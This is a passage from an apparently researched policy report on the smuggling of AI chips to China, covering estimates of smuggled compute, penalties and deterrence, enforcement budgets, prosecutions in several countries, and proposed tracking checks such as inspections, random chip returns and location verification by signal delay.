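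A low premium suggests that smuggled chips are easy to obtain, because smugglers who faced heavy losses would have to charge more. A high premium could mean either that seizures and refused orders are raising smugglers' costs or that buyers want the chips more. For instance, when the United States halted H20 sales in April 2025, Chinese companies lost access to the best Nvidia chip they could legally buy. The price of smuggled chips could have risen that month even if enforcement had not changed.

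Sales and waiting times help separate the two explanations. Better enforcement should raise the price, reduce sales and lengthen waits, while stronger demand should raise both the price and sales. Buyers of smuggled chips waited weeks rather than months in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggling grew by about two-thirds in 2025. This suggests that enforcement did little to restrict supply in either year, though it may have slowed the trade's growth.

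H200 prices will be a poor guide to American enforcement from 2026 onwards, because licensed imports could push the chip's premium down and Beijing's restrictions could push it up. The B200's premium would be more useful, because China has no legal supply to distort it.

### The share of China's computing power

CNAS compared the chips smuggled in 2024 with the other AI chips China acquired that year, mainly Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's Ascend. Smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the new capacity for training models (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of the new capacity for inference, which means running finished models (range 1% to 30%). The inference share is lower because CNAS assumed that the H20 reaches 80% of its theoretical speed for that work and the H100 only 12%.

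Epoch AI estimates a much higher share, with smuggled chips making up roughly a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025. By its figures, legal imports and domestic production had supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the 90% range for smuggling corresponds to a share of about 20% to 57%. Smuggling could therefore have been anything from a useful supplement to China's main source of computing power.

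Two differences explain much of the gap between the CNAS and Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI includes 2025, when smugglers brought in many more chips, and faster ones. It also compares chips by their theoretical speed, which undervalues the H20 for inference. The $18 billion of H20s that China imported count as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate of one third is therefore more reasonable as a share of China's capacity to train models than of its capacity to run them.

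Smuggled chips make up a smaller share of China's computing power if the total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be 16% of it, and Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 would be 24%. Grunewald thought in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together probably made up almost half of China's computing power. If so, Chinese companies would still have a large foreign source of computing power in rented chips even if physical shipments were perfectly controlled.

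Diverted chips made up a modest share of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, about 3% by Epoch AI's central estimate. That is roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* concludes that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to come close to the largest American cloud companies.

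Smuggling still matters, even though BIS had approved licensed sales of 879,000 chips by May 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November under the policy announced in December 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2025 is seven times that. Epoch AI does not predict whether smuggling grew or shrank in 2026. Looser rules and the break-up of several large networks may have reduced it, but many of the H200s that buyers expected never arrived, which may have increased it.

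## Detecting and punishing diversion at home and abroad

Closing a large smuggling network reduces smuggling for long only if other people decide that replacing the network isn't worth the risk. That depends on the fifth premise, that governments can punish those responsible wherever they are. American prosecutors have charged a growing number of people, and Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases. But companies are usually punished with fines, which do little to deter a company that has no assets to lose.

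### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a seller who cares only about money if the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it exceeds the profit from the sale. With a 10% margin and the maximum civil fine of twice the order's value, that chance has to exceed 5%, whatever the size of the order. On the Chinese appliance company's $120 million order, a solvent seller would risk a $240 million fine to earn $12 million.

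Epoch AI guesses that a quarter of diverted computing power comes to light, but investigators can discover a diversion without BIS fining the seller. If a quarter of cases come to light, BIS would have to impose the maximum fine in at least one in five of them to reach the 5% threshold. If only a tenth do, it would have to do so in half of them. BIS's largest penalties have been for companies that supplied forbidden customers themselves, so a careless reseller has little reason to expect one. Delay also weakens the threat. A seller who discounts future losses by 10% a year would treat a $240 million fine four years away as a loss of about $164 million today, which raises the threshold to 7.3%.

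People who knowingly divert chips may make a profit of much more than 10%. Taiwanese prosecutors estimate that one group made more than $21.2 million from 74 servers, or about $286,000 a server, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers*. If each server cost the group $500,000, the profit was 57% of the cost, and a fine of twice the cost would deter the group only if its chance of having to pay exceeded 29%.

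Even a large fine does little to deter a shell company, because BIS can collect only what the company has. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes a US attorney who described Hao Global, which bought H100 baseboards from Lenovo, as "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". Suppose the owners of such a company have moved the profit elsewhere and left $50,000 in the bank. BIS could then collect only $50,000 of a $240 million fine, so the scheme would be profitable even if the fine were certain. CSIS notes that pending bills could raise fines, but higher fines would deter only firms that can pay them.

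Even when nobody can collect a fine from a shell company, the people behind it can go to prison and lose the goods. If their margin is 10%, losing one shipment in ten wipes out their profit.

In the Taiwanese case, the authorities stopped 56 of the 130 servers that the group tried to send to China. If the group had already paid more than about $380,000 for each of those 56, it lost more on them than it made on the other 74. Servers with eight B300s, a newer chip than the B200, probably cost more than that, so the scheme may have lost money before any court passed a sentence. But if the group had not yet paid for the servers, the supplier may have borne most of the loss.

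### BIS's money and staff

Agents can seize goods only if they find them while they are still in a warehouse or on a plane. Published figures for BIS's budget vary widely, mainly because some cover the whole bureau and others only its enforcement work.

| Financial year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $54.7 million | Export enforcement, as approved by Congress |
| 2025 | $191 million | Whole bureau, as approved by Congress |
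| 2026 | $158.1 million | Export enforcement, as requested by BIS |
| 2026 | $303 million or $313 million | Whole bureau, as requested by the administration |
| 2026 | $235 million | Whole bureau, as approved by Congress |
| 2027 | $450 million | Whole bureau, as requested by the administration |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $106 million and 226 positions for enforcement, to hire many more agents in the United States and more than double the number of export control officers abroad. CNAS put the bureau's total request at $313 million, while Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) put it at $303 million. Neither report explains the difference.

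The House committee proposed the full $303 million and the Senate committee proposed $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final bill gave BIS $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's summary, and became law on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That was a 23% increase, while the administration had wanted at least 59%.

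Enforcement received about $67 million of the $235 million if it kept its earlier share, or about $99 million if it got the entire increase. Both are well short of the $158.1 million that BIS thought it needed. The $450 million request for 2027 would nearly double the bureau's budget, but the money would also have to pay for licensing, management and other work. Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not fully close the gap between BIS's duties and its resources.

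Staff abroad are especially scarce. In 2025 CNAS counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. As of May 2024, BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. If each of the six officers visited two sites a week for 45 weeks, they could make 540 visits a year, and twice as many officers could make 1,080. The larger number might be enough to inspect every large AI data centre in the region, but the officers also have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else that BIS controls. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also limit what they can do in China, where most of the diverted chips end up.

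More agents would not necessarily look in the right places. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) argues that BIS mostly investigates violations after the fact and needs help from the intelligence agencies to find smugglers sooner. It proposes placing intelligence staff alongside BIS's lawyers and engineers. Operation Gatekeeper partly supports this argument. The New York shipping company filed false export records for about two months before agents had a reason to search for them. But the government already had those records, so a better search of its own data might have been enough.

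### Charges and sentences

On 16 November 2026, the Departments of Commerce and Justice announced that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. Other totals are lower because they cover fewer cases. Dennis counts 11 people in four cases, while EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counts 14 in five. Dennis's $974 million total for diverted goods is not a reliable measure of the trade, because it adds a wire-transfer figure from one case to the value of hardware in the others, and some of that hardware never left the country.

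The two departments also credited the administration with an "eighteen-fold increase" in monetary penalties over the Biden administration, but gave no figures for either period. The comparison can hardly concern total penalties, since Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million in 2023. Eighteen times that would be $5.4 billion, and the large penalties announced since then total far less.

A charge also does not guarantee prompt punishment. Courts have entered judgments in some of the five cases that EconoTimes describes, though the article gives no prison terms, and one court excluded key evidence. Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, faced up to ten years in prison when he pleaded guilty. Sun, the contractor in the Super Micro case, has agreed to give prosecutors information and testimony on request. Sun is under home detention in New York and will not be sentenced until 8 September 2027, almost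 four years after the alleged scheme began.

Sentences for diverting ordinary microelectronics have been well below the 20-year maximum. In July 2024 a federal court in New York gave a three-year sentence to Maxim Marchenko, a Russian who had used shell companies in Hong Kong to buy American micro-displays for customers in Russia. The AI chip cases involve far more money, so judges may be harsher. But criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. A handful of three-year sentences passed soon after the crime might deter new schemes better than one long sentence in 2027.

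### Paying informants

Informants could help the authorities detect more diversion, and detect it sooner. In Gatekeeper, a representative of a logistics company told agents about the New Jersey warehouse. CNAS recommends rewarding informants, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, does. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. CNAS reports that this programme has helped to bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion since 2011, although the SEC would presumably have found some of those violations anyway. In April 2025 senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar programme for export controls.

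An informant would receive between $24 million and $72 million from a $240 million fine. A salesperson on a 1% commission would earn $1.2 million from the $120 million order, so reporting a colleague's false customer would pay at least 20 times as much as selling to one. Rewards this large would help with the problem in the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that insiders had more to gain from the sales than the company did.

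Informants receive a percentage of what the government collects, though, so the reward is small when the offender is a shell company with few assets. A warehouse worker who relabels boxes would gain almost nothing by reporting an employer with $50,000 in the bank. Congress could avoid this problem by also paying informants a share of the value of seized goods. Ten per cent of the $30.3 million of equipment that BIS detained in Gatekeeper would have been about $3 million.

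CNAS also wants Congress to allow *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty, as American law already permits for fraud against the government. An informant could then go to court even if BIS was too busy to pursue the case, but defending against a weak suit could ruin a small reseller that had done nothing wrong. Rewards for tips would also add to BIS's workload. The SEC received more than 18,000 tips in its 2023 fiscal year, and even a tenth as many would be a lot for BIS to investigate at its present size.

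### Reaching sellers abroad

Most of the resellers that matter are outside the United States. The EAR still cover their sales because "the law follows the goods". Avellar and Grunewald quote this phrase from government guidance to foreign companies. However, exercising authority over a foreign reseller is harder than claiming it. The table below sets out the main enforcement tools.

| Tool | What it requires | Main weakness |
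|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A decision by a committee of US agencies, without a trial | The owners can start again under another name |
| Order denying export privileges | A decision by BIS | A dishonest trader may ignore it |
| Civil fine | A BIS proceeding | BIS may have no way to collect from a firm without American assets |
| Refusal of supply | The cooperation of the chip maker and its distributors | The buyer may find used chips or a less careful reseller |
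| Extradition | An arrest abroad, usually under a treaty and for conduct that is also a crime there | The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan |
| Local prosecution | A local offence and a willing prosecutor | The other government sets the priorities |

A supplier can stop selling to a customer within a day, and a cloud company that Nvidia cuts off has few good alternatives. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year before BIS put the company on the Entity List. But losing future supplies is no threat to a front company created for a single order.

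The Super Micro case shows the difficulty with extradition. Chang, the former Taiwan sales manager, lives in Taiwan and is still at large, according to EconoTimes. An American indictment makes travel risky for Chang, but it does not put anyone in prison. For people who stay in Taiwan, the realistic prospect is prosecution there.

### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie to suppliers to get around them. The case over $390 million of servers started with an anonymous tip, and in February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia, a group of companies.

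According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The servers went on to Malaysia. The third man, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that another company would keep its servers and lease them out.

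The alleged crime is the false statement to the supplier. An end-user form does little to stop a dishonest buyer at the time of the sale, but it can later support a criminal case in a country that has no export control of its own on the goods. Sellers therefore have good reason to require a specific written statement from every buyer, including those they already trust, because a reseller who never had to name an end user has made no false statement to prosecute.

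Prosecutors added charges against four companies in July 2026. Police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Wei, who now faces 11 charges, allegedly used more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds to buy a house (Alkhatib 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The frozen assets are worth about US$43 million in total, or 11% of the value of the servers. That is close to the 10% margin assumed above, although the assets may not represent the group's whole profit.

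*Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges in November. Shi held senior posts at two companies that purportedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). At $400,000 each, the servers would be worth about $367 million, nearly the whole value of the case. Police say Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. Each of Shi's charges carries up to ten years in prison, and the fraud charges against the others carry up to 20. Five people and six companies were facing charges 21 months after the case reached court.

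Singapore complains that it has had little help from Washington. Its police asked Super Micro about servers bought by companies under investigation, but received "limited cooperation", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). In July 2025 the police asked the American authorities to help secure Super Micro's cooperation, and they have repeated the request several times since September 2025, with limited results. American prosecutors may have been protecting their own investigation, which led to the Super Micro indictment in March 2026. The Singaporean police could not fully check what buyers had told Super Micro, because the company and its records were in the United States.

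The lack of records may have hampered the police, who concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed, over possible false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and returned her passport, and she left the country the same day. Six other people they are investigating have not been in Singapore since the inquiry began. After BIS listed Megaspeed, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore would continue to investigate the company, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

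### Malaysia, Taiwan and Thailand

Malaysia has instead created its own rule for the chips. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone who exports American high-performance AI chips, or moves them through the country, needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule does not stop a shipment by itself, because a smuggler who declares servers as office equipment will not apply for a permit. But Malaysian officials can now seize the servers and charge the exporter without first proving that somebody lied to a supplier. BIS evidently did not think this was enough, since it included Malaysia among the five countries in its November 2026 rule.

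Taiwan's case is the most encouraging in Asia. The authorities acted quickly. Nvidia began shipping the B300 only in the second half of 2025, and prosecutors filed charges in August 2026. Prosecutors also charged an Nvidia manager, whom they call the "key figure" in authorising the release of the chips, according to ABC News. Of the 74 servers that reached China, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong.

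The group allegedly set up a company in Japan for the last eight servers. Prosecutors said that Nvidia's staff must visit any customer who buys more than eight high-end servers, so eight would have been the largest order that needed no visit. The number may be a coincidence, but a fixed threshold lets smugglers size their orders to avoid inspection. A seller could prevent this by also visiting some smaller customers chosen at random.

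Prosecutors in Taiwan want the five-year maximum sentence for four of the nine defendants. The maximum in the United States or Singapore is 20 years, but defendants who live in Taiwan are much more likely to serve a Taiwanese sentence than an American one.

Thailand appears to have brought no comparable case so far. Bloomberg has identified the firm that allegedly posed as the buyer of $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case as a Bangkok company, but the American indictment charges none of its executives.

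### The EU's ban on resale to Russia

The European Union has tried to reach foreign resellers through contracts. A rule passed in December 2023, which took effect on 20 March 2024, requires EU companies that sell certain sensitive goods, including the battlefield goods, to contractually bar buyers in most other countries from re-exporting them to Russia. Sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan are exempt. The contract must include adequate remedies for a breach, and a seller that learns of a breach must report it to its national authority.

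The European Commission's model clause lets the seller cancel the contract and charge a penalty, and it requires the buyer to look for diversion by later resellers. A Turkish trader who sends European bearings to Russia may break no Turkish law, but the clause gives the European seller grounds to sue. But it has the same weakness as a fine, because the seller must discover the breach and then collect from a trader who may have no assets. The seller must also be willing to sue a paying customer.

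No well-known study isolates the effect of the clause, and the timing makes such a study difficult. Four days after the EU adopted the clause, the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled trade supporting Russia's war industry, so any later fall in diversion could be due to either measure. The clause also missed most of the trade from the start. In 2023, firms based in the sanctioning countries made less than a tenth of the final sales of battlefield goods to Russia, and many Western-branded goods came from factories in Asia without passing through an EU exporter.

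The limited evidence suggests that pressure on banks had a stronger effect than the clause. India's exports of priority goods to Russia were still rising five months after the clause took effect, and collapsed only after the US Treasury warned Indian banks. This is a poor test of the clause, since few of those goods may have come from Europe. The warning also may not explain the whole fall. Still, nothing in the trade data suggests that a written promise alone prevented much diversion.

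The same clause could be more effective for AI servers, because a buyer who broke it could lose access to Nvidia's chips. It would give the seller a contractual reason to cut off a buyer before a government has proved wrongdoing. In Singapore, the written promise might also help prosecutors show that the buyer had deceived the supplier.

### Would more officers solve the problem?

CNAS argues that a larger budget for BIS would probably pay for itself. It estimates that each of several smuggling cases from 2024 could have led to a penalty of more than $200 million, which exceeded BIS's entire budget at the time. The argument is sound for solvent companies that broke the rules, but much weaker for front companies, which could not pay such a fine. More agents may still be worth their cost because they can seize goods, but Congress should not count on fines to fund them.

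Sceptics reply that new intermediaries appear faster than prosecutors can build cases. The Russian evidence supports this claim. New routes through Russia's neighbours took two to four months to set up, while the three early American chip schemes ran for 18 to 29 months before they surfaced. The sceptics' argument is strongest if buyers can easily replace a network that investigators have closed.

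Suppose a network carries chips at a steady rate until investigators close it, and the buyers then need time to set up another. The table gives the share of time that chips are flowing.

| Time until investigators close a network | Replacement takes 3 months | Replacement takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 89% | 67% |
| 12 months | 80% | 50% |
| 6 months | 67% | 33% |
| 3 months | 50% | 20% |

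Halving the life of a network from 24 months to 12 reduces the flow by only a tenth if a replacement takes three months, and by a quarter if it takes a year. If investigators closed networks within three months, they would cut the flow by 44% with three-month replacements and 70% with one-year replacements. Some buyers might also give up after losing their servers, but this effect is not included in the table.

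Small networks are probably close to the first column, since anyone can register a company and order ten servers. Large ones should take longer to replace, because a buyer of $2.5 billion of servers needs a great deal of money, convincing premises and a seller willing to accept its explanation. Two buyers, Company-1 and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known or suspected cases. If undiscovered diversion is similarly concentrated, more officers could reduce it considerably by finding such buyers sooner, but they would have little effect if most of it consists of small orders.

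More money would help, but it probably wouldn't solve most of the problem without faster seizures and more cooperation from other governments. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) reports that BIS has been putting more emphasis on enforcement while engaging less with industry. That is a poor choice if sellers and freight companies are the most likely to notice a suspicious buyer. Some improvements would cost very little. Helping the Singaporean police get Super Micro's records, for example, would need no new officers and might do more for a case abroad than another indictment of someone American agents cannot arrest.

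## Tracking chips after the sale

BIS keeps no register of who owns which AI chips, so nobody can settle the dispute over Megaspeed's missing chips by looking them up. Several researchers have proposed creating a register, or letting officials check where a chip is without relying on the owner's word. These proposals address weaknesses in the second premise, that sellers can tell who will end up with the goods, and the fourth, that somebody notices diversion when it happens.

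### Certified distributors and approved carriers

The US government could start by tracking chips from the first sale through the first delivery. Harithas, in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, proposes that it certify chip distributors and approve logistics companies in advance. At the time of sale, the seller would name the approved company that would carry the chips. That company would use a digital waybill, an electronic shipping document, and would tell BIS about any shipment that had not arrived within a set time. BIS could then make a spot check before the chips became too hard to trace.

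These rules might have stopped Hao Global's purchase from Lenovo if they had covered domestic sales. An approved carrier would have had to deliver the H100 baseboards to the supposed American user's address or report that they had not arrived. But the rules would have done little about Company-1, because it allegedly took delivery of its servers before another firm repacked them for China, and a carrier can confirm only the delivery.

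Certification is practical for distributors because there are only a few major ones, and the threat of losing a certificate would matter to them. The many small resellers they supply would be much harder to certify.

### Notice of large transfers

CNAS recommends that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership that involve more than 100 controlled items. The companies making the transfers would file the notices, so BIS could see who had passed chips to whom.

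This would reveal buyers who split their orders among distributors. Suppose a company buys 3,000 H200s from each of five distributors. Each distributor sees a medium-sized customer, but BIS would see all 15,000 chips, which need more than 22 megawatts of power. If the company has a 5-megawatt data centre, BIS would have a good reason to visit.

The number of notices would be manageable. If all 2.7 million Hopper chips that Nvidia sold in 2024 had changed hands three times, in lots of about 100, BIS would have received about 81,000 notices. Many real orders are far larger, so the number would probably be lower.

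Which sales need a notice depends largely on what counts as an item. A sale of 13 eight-chip servers (104 chips) needs one if each chip counts, but if a whole server counts as one item, even a sale of 100 such servers (800 chips) does not. Either way, a buyer could split an order to stay below the threshold, so adding up each buyer's purchases over a year would be better.

A smuggler who sells chips into China will not report the sale, but the notices would still help investigators if they included serial numbers. If a chip turned up in Shenzhen, BIS could look up its last reported owner and ask that company what had happened to it. At present, investigators may have to get the chip's ownership history from several firms in several countries.

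### How Avellar and Grunewald rated the checks

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods of checking chips, buyers and uses, all of which they think could be in place within about a year. Their effectiveness ratings assume three kinds of opponent: well-funded organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through shells or intermediaries, and brokers that exist mainly to supply forbidden customers. A "high" rating means that all three would find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated opponent could get around a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" method alone.

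The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement. They did not test the methods against people trying to cheat, and they weighed costs without formal modelling. The table covers the methods that track chips or audit exporters.

| Method | Who would check | Effectiveness | Access required | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Exporter, private auditor or BIS | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers, hidden owners |
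| Site inspection | Private auditor or BIS | High | Invasive | Staged equipment |
| Fixed cameras | Private auditor or BIS | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Fake video |
| Guided video tour | Private auditor or BIS | Medium | Relatively invasive | Fake video |
| Short-notice return of chips | BIS | High | Relatively invasive | Replicas, swapped serial numbers |
| Signal delay | Chip makers and BIS | High | Not invasive | Chips that are switched off, compromised servers |
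| Audit of customer checks | Private auditor and BIS | Medium | Not invasive | Exporters that fail to report large customers |

Avellar and Grunewald describe short-notice returns and signal delay as new methods, so the high ratings for both are based on reasoning about how they should work. Nvidia now uses signal delay to check some customers' chips, but the ratings are not based on the results of those checks. Site inspections have been used for a long time and have worked less well than their rating suggests.

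### Documents and private auditors

An auditor can trace documents by picking a random sample of chips and following each one from the factory to the data centre through contracts, invoices, waybills and warehouse receipts, checking for quantities, companies or destinations that do not match. Certifiers of sustainable commodities already do something similar. A document audit would probably have exposed the batch of 85 A100s in Operation Gatekeeper, because the batch's papers listed four different places.

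Avellar and Grunewald would use the method mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers, so it would miss most diversion by resellers. They think language models could do much of the reading, on an online platform run by BIS.

BIS does not have enough people to do many of these checks itself. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, has proposed that BIS accredit private auditors, who could review exporters' customer checks and inspect data centres. BIS's platform would compare the auditors' reports with export licences and shipping records. It would alert an official if an exporter had sold many chips to a customer without filing a check.

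No such accreditation exists yet, but it could allow many more inspections. BIS's six officers in the region could make about 540 visits a year. At the same pace, 50 private auditors could make 4,500.

The auditors' independence would matter more than their number. In the Super Micro case, a sales manager allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose clients. BIS could reduce the incentive to overlook problems by assigning auditors to companies and repeating a random sample of the auditors' inspections.

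### Visits to data centres

Before a site inspection, the data centre would send the inspector its export licence, a plan of its racks and a list of serial numbers. The inspector would then check a random sample of chips, photograph them and report any differences. BIS often lacks a good list now, because its licence and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many are at a particular site. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from foreign data centres in its "validated end user" programme, and could extend this duty to others.

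Inspectors should do more than read labels, given the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald want them to confirm that machines work and to look for stickers that have been tampered with. Inspectors should also verify the identity of anyone who shows them around, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A stronger test is to have a running chip identify itself with its internal cryptographic key, which a copied sticker cannot reproduce.

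Inspectors can also miss places they do not know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, relied heavily on routine checks of individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. Similarly, an AI company might account for every chip at the data centre it shows to inspectors while the rest of its purchases are in China, so inspectors need to know everything the company bought.

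Video inspections are cheaper than in-person ones. A data centre could install fixed cameras, or its staff could carry a camera around while an auditor directed them remotely. The main danger is that somebody replaces the real feed with AI-generated video. Auditors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras can also film one another, so that anyone tampering with one is recorded by another.

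### Asking for chips back

A government can also require owners to send in chips for inspection. BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a register of chips and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that each chip was genuine and return it. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

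A few requests can reveal large-scale diversion. Suppose a company bought 10,000 chips and sent 2,000 of them to China. If BIS asks the company to produce 20 chips chosen at random, there is about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8^20) that at least one will be missing. If the company diverted only 200 chips, BIS would have about a one-in-three chance of catching it with 20 requests, and would need 114 requests for a 90% chance.

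Megaspeed would have been an easy case for random checks. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of its 136,000 chips. If those chips had left the region, a request for ten chips chosen at random would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If they were in a warehouse, as Nvidia later said, Megaspeed could have unboxed the requested chips and sent them in.

The burden on honest owners should be small. Researchers who studied 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would already replace about 45 a year. Avellar and Grunewald expect random returns to add only a small fraction to this work. Twenty requests a year would increase it by nearly half, but that is still very few chips for a company that size, and BIS could lend replacements.

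The deadline may need to be shorter than 48 hours, since Shenzhen is about four hours from Singapore by air. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the first trials to a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Checks on high-performance computers after 1998

Congress has ordered large-scale inspections of exported computers before. In the defence authorization act for the 1998 financial year, it required exporters to notify the government before sending high-performance computers to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. It also told the Commerce Department to verify each of these computers after delivery. The rules applied to computers above a threshold of 2,000 million theoretical operations per second, which the government had to raise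 repeatedly because ordinary desktop computers passed it within a few years.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted in 1998 that such visits could show where a computer was but revealed little about how its owner used it. GAO later reported in *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used* (2004) that Commerce approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern in the financial years 2000 to 2002 and completed checks on 428 of them, or about 6%. These figures cover licensed goods of all kinds, so they indicate how little Commerce inspected overall, but not what share of high-performance computers it checked.

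The GAO also found that officials on these visits frequently did not check whether users were obeying the licence conditions, and often lacked the technical training to do so. It reported that China restricted access to sites and that the results of the visits had little influence on later licensing decisions.

AI chips are easier to inspect in some ways, because a running chip can prove its identity and most chips sit in large data centres. Inspectors would also work mainly in countries more cooperative than China. But the precedent suggests that a legal duty to inspect can't be relied on without both enough trained inspectors and a clear consequence for a failed inspection.

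### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification can replace some of those visits with a measurement. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than half the reply time multiplied by the signal's speed. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre and 300,000 in a vacuum. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away if the signal travelled through fibre, and at most 1,500 kilometres away by any route. The chip is usually much closer, because cables are rarely straight and network equipment adds delay.

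Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Singapore, and the chip replies to a landmark there within 10 milliseconds. The table shows where else the chip might be.

| Place | Approximate distance from Singapore | Could a chip there reply within 10 milliseconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | 25 km | Yes |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | Yes |
| Jakarta | 900 km | Yes, over a very direct cable |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | Not through ordinary fibre |
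| Hainan, in southern China | 2,000 km | No |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | No |

The reply proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen, which is what BIS most wants to know, but it does not prove that the chip is in Singapore. A limit of 2 milliseconds would reduce the radius to 200 kilometres in fibre, but that would still include Johor, where many of Malaysia's data centres are. The reply also does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could be renting it over the internet, and an auditor would have to check the data centre's billing records and usage logs to find out.

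The test is less useful near China. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a landmark in the city within 1 millisecond for the test to rule out China completely. This is one reason Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near high-risk places.

A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. An owner could send the signal by a longer route to hide the chip's location, but this would not help if the rules required a fast reply. Owners could also use private high-speed cables to make a distant chip seem closer than it would over the public internet, though the signal still could not travel faster than light. Taking control of a landmark would be a more serious attack, because the attacker could falsify the measured time.

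The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about the price of 30 to 40 eight-chip servers. Developers have already built a basic version that works on H100s.

### Chips in a warehouse

A chip in a box has no power or network connection, so it cannot reply to a location check. A missing reply could mean that the chip is waiting to be installed, that it is broken, or that somebody is using it in China without letting it contact a landmark. Jensen Huang told the Senate that servers often stay in boxes for weeks or months, which would give a diverter a plausible excuse for the missing reply.

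BIS could set a deadline requiring owners to connect new chips within, say, 90 days or show them to an inspector. That would reveal missing chips much sooner than the early American investigations did. But many chips can disappear in 90 days, and the busiest stretch of the alleged Super Micro scheme lasted only a few weeks. Sellers could limit such losses by refusing a customer's second large order until most of the chips in the first had responded. They would then have evidence of what the customer did with the first order, which is more reliable than a promise about the second.

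Location checks would also do little about chips already in China. A software update might add the feature to an older H100, but whoever has a smuggled one has no reason to install it.

### Nvidia's own software

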